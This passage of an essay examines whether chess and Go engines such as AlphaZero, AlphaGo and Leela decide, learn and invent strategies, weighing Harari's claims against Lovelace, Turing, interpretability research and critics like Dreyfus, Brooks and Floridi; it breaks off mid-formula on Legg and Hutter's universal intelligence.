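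An ordinary coffee machine also fails, although it works automatically once someone presses a button. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari said that it is "simply doing whatever it was pre-programmed by humans to do". He then imagined a machine that tells an approaching customer that it has been watching them for weeks, predicts from their expression and the time of day that they want an espresso, and has already made one. Harari holds that this machine has learned something and made a decision. If it then offers a drink of its own invention ("Bestpresso" in the lecture), it also meets his third criterion. He knew of no such machine on the market, but said that chess and Go engines already surpass people in agency and creativity within their games.

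Learning and deciding go together in this example, but they don't have to. A designer could program the machine to brew an espresso whenever someone approaches before nine in the morning. That machine would also brew before anyone asked, but few people would credit it with a decision, because the designer had already decided when it would brew. After training, AlphaZero learns nothing from the game it is playing, yet it picks a move in every position. To test the first criterion separately from learning, we have to ask what determines which move it picks.

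### The argument from unpredictable moves

Harari states that engines decide their own moves but hardly argues for it. The argument behind the claim seems to be this:

1. The programmers cannot name the engine's move in advance.
2. The move depends on the engine's own evaluation of the alternatives.
3. Therefore the decision is the engine's.

The first premise is true of modern engines in most positions, because their programmers play far worse than the engines do. A second copy running on the same position, with identical settings and no random element, would return the same move, but it would have to repeat the whole search. The designer of a coffee machine, by contrast, can say which drink each button produces without switching the machine on.

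Unpredictability is not enough for a decision, however. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, and a program that picked one of 35 legal moves at random would be harder to predict than Stockfish. People can at least expect an engine's moves to lead to a win. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares a strong chess program to a time machine that checks the future and returns a move that will win. Real programs are not that good, but a human master has no better way to guess the next move than to work out which move wins. Masters could exploit the habits of early programs, such as moving the queen too much, but people can no longer spot such habits unaided in modern chess programs. Yudkowsky added a note conceding that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had undermined part of this argument for Go, though not for chess.

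So an observer can predict where an engine's moves will lead but not the moves themselves, and with a die can predict neither. This does not show that the engine decides anything, because rainwater on a hillside also takes a path that is hard to predict and usually reaches the valley. But water does not compare routes. It will collect in a hollow even if only a one-inch rise separates it from a clear way down. The argument therefore rests mainly on the second premise, that the engine compares alternatives.

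The code of an engine that searches shows that its move depends on the evaluation of the alternatives. Minimax and tree search both calculate values for the available moves, and the engine uses these values to choose. In the earlier example with moves A and B, the engine rejected A because one reply made it worth −2. If that reply were illegal, A would be worth +3 and the engine would play it. It is less clear that the evaluation is the engine's own.

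### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic objection to the idea that an engine makes its own decisions dates from 1843, more than a century before the first strong chess programs. That year, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Applied to chess, the objection is that every addition and comparison in Stockfish carries out an instruction, so the move it plays is only an indirect result of what people ordered.

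Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every line of a chess program and still not know what it will play on move 30. Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught or result from following well-known principles.

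The fact that machines can surprise people is a good answer to the claim that they can only return what people already know, but it does not show that they make decisions. A pocket calculator can surprise almost anyone with the product of two seven-digit numbers, but it has no alternatives to choose between.

A better answer to Lovelace is that an instruction can describe a way of choosing an action, such as "search the possible continuations and play the move with the most visits", instead of naming the action, such as "brew an espresso". AlphaGo's developers wrote instructions for choosing moves, and none of the developers ordered the 37th move of the second game against Lee Sedol. Similarly, if a chess club asks a member to buy the best clocks available for £500, the member chooses the clocks, even though the club set the budget and the purpose. The comparison is imperfect because the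 member, unlike an engine, could refuse.

The distinction between naming an action and describing a way of choosing one is not perfectly clear. A coffee machine with four buttons also follows a general procedure, checking which button someone has pressed and making the corresponding drink. But its designer considered all four cases and specified a drink for each. Nobody could do this for chess, because a table with a move for every position would be impossibly large. A chess engine has to work out moves that nobody gave it, and in most positions after the opening, nobody has even considered which move to play.

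### Deep Blue's evaluation and AlphaZero's

Lovelace's objection looks stronger against Deep Blue than against AlphaZero. If Deep Blue rated a safe king above an extra pawn, its engineers could trace this to terms and weights they had chosen. AlphaZero's evaluations came from self-play, and no engineer chose the value of any parameter in the trained network. In 1950, Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, and he found this hard to reconcile with the view that machines do only what we know how to order. Harari's remark about pre-programmed coffee machines suggests that he would also judge the two engines differently.

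The origin of an engine's evaluation matters for whether the engine has learned, which is Harari's second criterion, but it matters less for whether the engine decides. Suppose engineers copied all of AlphaZero's parameters by hand into a second machine, without training it. Both machines would search the same positions and choose the same moves by the same steps, so it would be strange to say that only the first was deciding. Whether a machine is making a choice depends on how it uses its evaluation, and Deep Blue used its evaluation to compare alternatives just as AlphaZero does. Deep Blue's engineers had views about king safety in general, but they had no view on nearly all of the individual positions it examined.

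AlphaZero's decisions are still more its own than Deep Blue's were. Both engines chose their moves, but Deep Blue rated quiet positions by standards that came from its engineers' judgements about chess, while AlphaZero learned its standards from the results of its training games.

### Strong chess without search

One could object that even AlphaZero's comparison of alternatives isn't its own, because people wrote the search. This objection doesn't apply to a network that plays without search. But if such a network goes from a position to a move in a single pass, it might only be reacting to patterns on the board, like a player who sees a chance to attack two pieces at once and takes it without considering what comes next.

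Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess by predicting another engine's scores for moves. They took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play a game, their program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

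The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move. It could not have solved them from memory, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network of the same size and found that it consistently chose legal moves even in positions very unlike its training data.

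Search still makes a large difference, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Leela's policy network alone was rated 2292, while the full engine with 400 search steps a move was rated 2858.

When the searchless program is winning easily, it predicts a score close to 100% for many moves, and it has no record of what it played before. In one game, a smaller version of the program passed over a forced mate in three moves and began a mate in five, and nothing ensured that it would continue with that mate on its next turn. The program sometimes failed to win because of this, so Ruoss and colleagues added a check. If the best five moves all score above 99%, and Stockfish confirms this, Stockfish picks among them. A person who decides on a mating attack has usually decided on more than the next move, but without this check the program only compares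 its options at every turn and never commits to a plan.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

The network in that program might have learned to look ahead internally, or it might have learned an enormous number of rules of thumb. We cannot determine which from playing strength alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines what happens inside Leela's policy network when it plays without search. The network has 15 layers, or successive stages of calculation, and at each layer it keeps a separate list of numbers for every square of the board, so researchers can study where it stores information about a move.

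To find positions that simple rules of thumb would get wrong, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller version of Leela did not. In one of them, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where Black's pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information on the square h4 should already matter when it chooses the knight move.

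To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network twice, first on the puzzle and then on a slightly altered position in which the network rated the winning move lower. They copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct move. In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares that were not expected to matter and were the same in both positions, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

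They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. One number in it controls how much information passes between those two squares, and the network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a small program to read the destination of the later move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a program trained the same way on a network with random parameters.

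This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the results are weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play in each puzzle, and deciding between moves requires considering at least two lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether a chess network considers alternative lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good continuations, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. When he disturbed the network's information about a later move in one continuation, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network was weighing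 the two continuations against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. He says that his results cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The second premise does not depend on the answer to that question. It requires the move to depend on what would follow from each alternative, and Cruz's experiment shows this dependence in at least some positions. Nobody wrote this look-ahead into the network, and the researchers had to run experiments to find it. Lovelace's description of a machine that does what people know how to order it to do does not fit this case well.

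*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) complicates the earlier findings with 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network had found the right move but the final output was a different one. The researchers identified these puzzles by working out which move the network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. They repeated the earlier tests and found that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

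Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for safe play that the network has learned, which is sensible in most games but overrides the look-ahead in these positions. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. So the second premise is not always true of the network alone, because its move can go against its own evaluation. Given enough search, the full engine finds the right moves, because the search also uses the value output.

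### Deciding how to win

If an engine with search satisfies both premises, the argument supports calling the decision the engine's in the sense that the engine selects the action, but not in the sense that it chooses the action's purpose. Stockfish selects its moves by comparing alternatives, and nobody else selects them during a match, but people decided that it should try to win.

Some of Harari's examples suggest the second. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he describes AI as a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. Such a knife would choose its own purpose. A chess engine is more like a knife that always cuts salad but works out for itself where to cut.

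In Morning Calm's *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang similarly objected to Harari that AI may find the best means to a goal but does not yet set the goal, and that people remain free to reject its suggestions. Harari replied that recommendations have great and growing power, citing people who follow a navigation app with little thought. This is a fair reply to the point about rejecting suggestions, but it does not answer the point about goals, since a driver who follows the app at every turn has still chosen the destination.

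A player who uses an engine for analysis can reject its moves, but in a tournament between engines, the engines play their moves without a person approving them first.

Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). He has since stopped calling it a tool, but the earlier description suits a chess engine. People use the engine to win games or check their own moves, and within that task it decides what to play.

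## Whether an engine learns and invents strategies

Harari also requires an agent to learn and to invent, and he takes much of his evidence from one move in Go.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory along the side and the other player gains influence over the centre. Players had long thought that a shoulder hit so far from the edge gave away too much territory. CleanTechnica's *How “Move 37” Revealed The Perils Of AI* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalling that the professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. It later proved pivotal, and AlphaGo won the game.

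AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make this move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It could estimate this because it had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. A low prior probability delays the search of a move but does not rule it out, because the bonus for an untried move grows with the total number of visits.

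Suppose that c_puct is 5 and the search has made 40,000 visits. Of these, 30,000 went to a conventional move with a prior of 0.5 and an average value of 0.05. That move's total is 0.05 + 5 × 0.5 × 200 / 30,001, or about 0.07. An untried move with a prior of 0.0001 is valued as a draw, at 0, so its total is 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 200 / 1 = 0.10, and the search examines it next. If the new position is worth 0.15, the move's total rises to 0.20 and the search returns to it. If the average stays high, the move ends up with the most visits. These numbers are made up, but AlphaGo probably came to prefer move 37 in roughly this way.

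In his book *Nexus* (2024) and in a newspaper article that CleanTechnica summarizes, Harari draws two lessons from AlphaGo's move. He argues that AI is alien, because it explored parts of the game that millions of people had never considered, and that it is unfathomable, because Suleyman's team could not explain how AlphaGo chose the move.

Anyone with a record of the search can see which continuations the engine examined and what values it gave them, so its play is less mysterious than the second lesson implies. However, the record would not contain a reason in terms a Go player would use, because the value network returns only a number.

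A surprising move does not show that a program has learned anything. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how Deep Blue's play in the second game of the 1997 match astonished Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating. But Deep Blue had learned very little. To find out what an engine has learned, researchers have to look at how its network changes in training.

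### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network at different stages of training. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and, for each position, calculated a value for each concept, such as how safe the king is or whether a player still has both bishops. Some of the formulas for these values came from Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could predict the values in new positions.

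Few of the more complex concepts were predictable early in training, but many became much more predictable from about step 32,000 of the million training steps. From step 64,000, the numbers in the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important from step 32,000. The value the network implicitly gave each piece settled near the figures that beginners learn from books. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions and gave a similar account. He thought that the version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged material, and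 that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety.

Nobody gave AlphaZero these concepts or rewarded it for acquiring them, so it seems fair to say that it learned them in training. The network did more than store good moves, because the information carried over to positions from human games, which it had never seen. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only that the information is present. The network might not use it, or might represent something else that usually accompanies the human concept.

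AlphaZero learned its openings in a different order from people. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and other first moves became common only later. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 0 means everyone plays the same move and 4.32 means all 20 are equally likely. The variety in human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, while in three training runs of AlphaZero it fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02.

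The runs also produced different opening play. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with the Berlin Defence or the more traditional a-pawn move. Two of four runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and made the pawn move more likely. Players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it, and the two replies are now considered about equal. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so nobody at DeepMind chose which defence each run would play more often.

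These results count against a strong reading of Harari's first lesson. In his 2024 interview, Harari said he calls AI "alien" because it thinks and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. But AlphaZero spent much of its training rediscovering what chess players already knew, even though it had never seen a human game.

### New concepts for grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues mostly searched for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lacked. In any position, AlphaZero's search favours one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the difference and that it corresponds to a list of weights, v, on the network's internal numbers. They looked for a v with few non-zero entries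 that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t. Here z⁺(t) stands for the internal numbers at step t of the favoured line, and z⁻(t) for those at the same step of a rejected one. A concept in this sense is something that the favoured positions have more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers kept only those that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games, and rejected any concept that the human positions could account for equally well. This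 removed 27.1% of the rest.

The novelty test is weaker than it sounds because it uses AlphaZero's network to represent both sets of positions. The network trained on AlphaZero's own games, and that alone may make it represent positions from such games in more detail.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse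 on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop took two moves to get there instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

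Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think this is less likely for players who already search for such moves routinely.

*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that AlphaGo's knowledge is entirely implicit, whereas people can discuss and write down what they know, and that the only way to get at this knowledge is to play against the program. Schut and colleagues found another way to get at an engine's knowledge, but they had to extract it themselves, and they admit that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. An engine can therefore have a new strategy that it can't explain but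 that others can learn from.

### How people played after AlphaGo

Engines' strategies would be of little use to human players if they all depended on calculating faster than people can. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo to compare each move's chance of winning with that of KataGo's own choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after 2016.

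They also identified the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to produce a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. After 2016, novel moves came earlier in the game than the previous trend would predict. Before 2016, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, so players had become much better at choosing them.

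Memorizing KataGo's moves does not seem to explain all of the improvement in human play. Quality also improved among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left known sequences. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment that supports the view that engines caused the improvement. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

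In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) estimates that the change was smaller. He analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mostly using the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. The main families of openings were still those people had established in the twentieth century, and the shift was much smaller than that of the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan abandoned openings that had been standard for centuries.

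The two studies are compatible because Shin and colleagues counted new moves anywhere in the first 60, including new continuations within old families. People learned many better moves from engines but kept their general approach to the opening. Beheim also points out that programs trained without human games came to play much the same openings as people.

### What counts as an invention

An opening novelty is a useful comparison because nobody doubts that a grandmaster who plays one is an agent. In chess, a novelty is a move that no one has played before in that position in a recorded game. This standard is very easy to meet. In the data of Shin and colleagues, more than half of the Go games had left known sequences before move 10, and even a beginner's blunder can be new. An invention should also be good, and not merely by luck.

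It also matters who the move is new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin Defence, which chess players already knew, so the discovery was new only to AlphaZero. A student who works out the Berlin without having read about it makes the same kind of discovery. Move 37 was new in human history, at least as a serious option in that kind of position. Both moves were good, and neither was a lucky guess, because the programs had evaluated what might follow.

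Another objection is that engines only find moves and never create anything. The rules of Go fix every possible game in advance, so move 37 was available for thousands of years before anyone played it. Ke Jie, the world's top player in 2017, spoke of Go as something to be discovered after he lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. He said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

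The rules of chess fix which games are possible. If this means that engines don't invent strategies, then grandmasters don't either. The Berlin Defence was possible under the rules before anyone played it. The same argument would mean that poets don't invent poems, since the alphabet fixes every possible poem of a given length. "Discovery" may be the better word for finding a strong move in a game with fixed rules, but it applies equally to people and engines.

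People can also change the rules. In the 1920s and 1930s, Go players began giving White extra points to offset Black's advantage of moving first, and this later became standard. Kramnik proposed several variants of chess, and researchers used AlphaZero to explore how they would play out. Boden calls creativity exploratory when it works within an existing set of possibilities, and transformational when it changes that set. AlphaZero's part was exploratory, because it found good ways to play games that Kramnik had devised. A grandmaster's opening novelty is exploratory too, so by this comparison engines invent strategies in the same sense as grandmasters, but do not invent games.

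### Creativity as evidence of agency

Harari uses invention as a sign of agency. Some philosophers, including Berys Gaut in *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), instead hold that a thing must be an agent to be creative. A snowflake may have a new and beautiful pattern, but the cloud that produced it was not being creative. For Gaut, a creative act needs a relevant purpose, some understanding that goes beyond mechanical search, judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the result.

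On this view, arguing that AlphaGo is an agent because it is creative would be circular, since we would have to know that it is an agent before we could call move 37 creative. Harari could avoid the circle by using "invent" to mean only producing something new and good. But then invention would no longer imply agency, because natural selection produced wings and eyes, and few people would call it an agent.

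How AlphaGo produced the move is better evidence than the move's novelty. Gaut's conditions are useful here even to someone who rejects his definition. AlphaGo evaluated possible results, and the goal of winning explains its choices. It is harder to judge whether AlphaGo understood anything. Its search is mechanical in the sense that it follows a fixed rule, but the networks that guide it contain learned distinctions.

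Psychologists who study problem-solving in animals ask whether an animal can try out possible actions in its mind before acting. In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of this "mental scenario building". In her view, AlphaGo therefore has one important part of creative problem-solving but lacks another, the ability to use this skill on very different problems.

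Her account avoids Gaut's circle because it starts from how a system solves problems. It best fits engines that search. The searchless network that plays at grandmaster level builds no explicit search tree, and would qualify only if look-ahead inside a network also counts. One could also question the comparison with animals, because AlphaGo tries out moves using the exact rules of Go, whereas an animal has to guess what its actions will do. MuZero comes closer to the animal's situation because it searches with a learned model.

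### Learning that stops before the game

AlphaZero meets Harari's second criterion, learning and changing in unforeseen ways, only during training. Its network no longer changes when it plays a match. DeepMind's researchers expected training to make it stronger, but they did not foresee which defence it would play most in a given run.

One might reply that past learning is enough for agency. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories, but they still make choices using what they learned earlier, and it would be wrong to deny that they are agents. A finished engine similarly relies on knowledge from training but retains nothing for the next game.

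This reply is a better defense of the engine's agency than of Harari's criterion. His imagined coffee machine learns about its customers while they use it, but AlphaZero would be no better prepared for its hundredth game against the same person than for its first.

An engine also doesn't start its own learning. Engineers decide when to train it and for how long. People don't choose how learning changes their brains, but they can notice a weakness and decide to practise. KataGo's developers had to notice its weakness in the "flying dagger" opening and decide to train it on that opening.

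A programmer could let an engine keep training on its games against the members of a chess club. That engine would be much closer to Harari's coffee machine, although it would still choose each move the same way as before.

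## The objection that an engine works only in a designed world

AlphaZero plays chess on 64 squares, with six kinds of piece and a definition of winning that people wrote before it started. The same computer would do nothing in a jungle. Harari used jungles as an example when he described his critics' view, according to Video Highlight. The critics conclude that a chess engine is not a true agent and that such programs will never challenge people outside their narrow environments. Harari replies that all intelligence depends on its environment. He accepts most of the critics' facts but disputes their conclusions.

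Someone raising this objection could argue that an animal has to find out what is around it, what it can do there and what is worth doing, whereas people have settled all three questions for a chess engine in advance. The engine only has to calculate, and on this view, calculating the answer to someone else's question is not acting.

The objection combines five claims: that people built the engine's environment; that this environment is narrow; that it is closed and fully specified, so the rules cover everything that can happen in it; that the engine runs on electricity people supply; and that it can do nothing outside the game.

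All five claims are true of ordinary engines, but it is less clear what they show. A claim might show that an engine does not act at all, that it can reach goals in very few environments, or only that it has little power to change the world. A paralysed man who can only blink has very little power, but he can still decide whom to answer.

### Worlds built for programs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of the argument against programs that worked in "micro-worlds", small artificial domains. The best known was a simulated table of coloured blocks, where Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could move the blocks and discuss them in typed English. Some researchers hoped to master many such domains and then join them. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus replied that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world. He argued that even buying something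 in a shop makes sense only against a background of other things people know and care about, so no collection of separate domains would add up to that background.

The objection is about generality. Dreyfus classed chess and Go as formal games too large to calculate completely. He doubted that counting out moves could replace a master's sense of which part of a position deserves attention. Deep Blue showed that it could in chess, and AlphaGo's policy network learned something like that sense. But no engine has disproved his point about joining micro-worlds together, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each of its three games.

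The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to chess as a starting point for AI. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move around, and comparatively little time to get from there to expert reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is the easier part. His group built robots that dealt directly with ordinary rooms, including one called Herbert that wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. His title means that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it cannot play chess. His argument implies that chess is a poor test of intelligence, but not that a chess program isn't an agent.

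In a 1991 essay, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks added a criticism that applies more directly to engines. He argued that researchers did the hard work of abstraction themselves and left their programs little to do but search. A camera pointed at a chess game also records shadows, a coffee cup and a player's sleeve. Someone has to work out that only the pieces, their squares and a few facts about earlier moves matter. People did this for AlphaZero before its first training game, so some of the intelligence in its play is theirs.

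The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of preparation "enveloping". In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. Floridi's favourite example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which a simple machine could clean plates, rather than a humanoid robot to stand at the sink, and people load the plates to suit the machine. He argues in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) that people are adapting more and more of the world to machines in this way. A chess engine's envelope is complete, because its environment contains only what the program can handle.

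Floridi still describes AI as a form of agency, but one without intelligence. In his view, enveloping helps explain how a system can succeed with so little understanding. One can therefore accept that engines work only in designed environments and conclude that they are unintelligent agents.

A designed environment does not by itself count against agency. People design a laboratory maze and decide where to put the food, but a rat in the maze is still looking for food. Brooks's point about abstraction is more serious, because it reduces how much of the work we can credit to the engine. But the engine still has to choose between moves, because deciding which details of the world matter in chess does not settle whether to sacrifice a knight in a particular position.

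### What a closed world supplies

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that board games suit AI because they have a formal representation and a reward structure that is often explicit and clear. AlphaZero's two main methods, search and self-play, both depend on this. Search works because the rules determine the exact result of every move. Self-play works because a program can play millions of games without damaging anything and score each one by the rules, with no human judge.

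*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what such a setting leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold a model of the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter how he thinks. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller to mark where she ends and the world begins. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She also has to reason about herself as one of the things in it, and she is made of parts that she or something else could change.

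An engine is mostly in Alexei's position. It receives the full board position without errors, along with a list of every move it can make. No sequence of moves can rewrite its evaluation function or cut off its opponent's electricity. But even with the exact rules, it has to estimate where most positions lead. The computer's speed also affects play, because searching uses up time on the clock and an engine on a slow machine can't search as deeply.

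Demski and Garrabrant call both Alexei and Emmy agents. They worry that theories built for Alexei leave out problems that Emmy can't avoid, such as how to reason about a world that contains her. On their account, an engine is a simpler kind of agent than an animal. Comparing engines to Alexei is a little generous to them, because he is a person with a life outside the game and could stop playing.

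The interface between program and game can also spare the program work that a human player must do. Canaan and colleagues give an example from the video game StarCraft II, where DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from players. DeepMind then changed the program so that it had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One match is weak evidence, but part of AlphaStar's earlier advantage may have come from what its designers let it see. Chess engines have a smaller advantage of the same kind, because they never overlook a bishop in the far corner while looking at the other side of the board.

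### Whether AlphaGo plays Go

In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2019) raises a different doubt, about whether a program that knows only the board can be playing the game at all. Lyre starts with what the pieces mean. The word "tree" refers to trees, and no rule of grammar determines this. A knight in chess doesn't refer to anything. It only has to look different from the other pieces, and its meaning comes from the role the rules give it. The same is true of a Go stone. A program that has learned these roles has therefore learned everything essential about meaning within the game, even without contact with the outside world, so at this stage of the argument the closed environment supports the engine's case.

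Lyre then considers Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that rules exist only within a public practice, in which people can correct each other. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates a copy of part of England in the wilderness and lets it exist for two minutes. One inhabitant does exactly what an English mathematician does while calculating. On Lyre's reading, Wittgenstein holds that this man is not calculating, because he has no place in the practice of mathematics. By the same standard, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it has no place in the practice of Go.

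Lyre presents this as the consequence of a radical and controversial view, and for practical purposes he assumes that a machine can know rules. His treatment of translation programs also weakens the conclusion. He says that they acquire an indirect social grounding because they learn from texts that members of a language community wrote. But the first AlphaGo learned from games between human experts. If texts ground a program in the practice of a language, expert games should do something similar for Go. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, would be a better example for Lyre.

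Engines have also become part of how people play chess and Go. They play against people on public Go servers, and professionals train with them and study their moves. Engines take part only because people include them, but the same is true of a child whose parents are teaching her to play.

Even if Lyre's conclusion is right, it doesn't settle whether AlphaGo is an agent. The two-minute man is moving his pencil, whether or not this counts as mathematics. Similarly, AlphaGo could select its moves without playing Go in Wittgenstein's demanding sense.

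### Measuring narrowness

Narrowness is easier to assess with a number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

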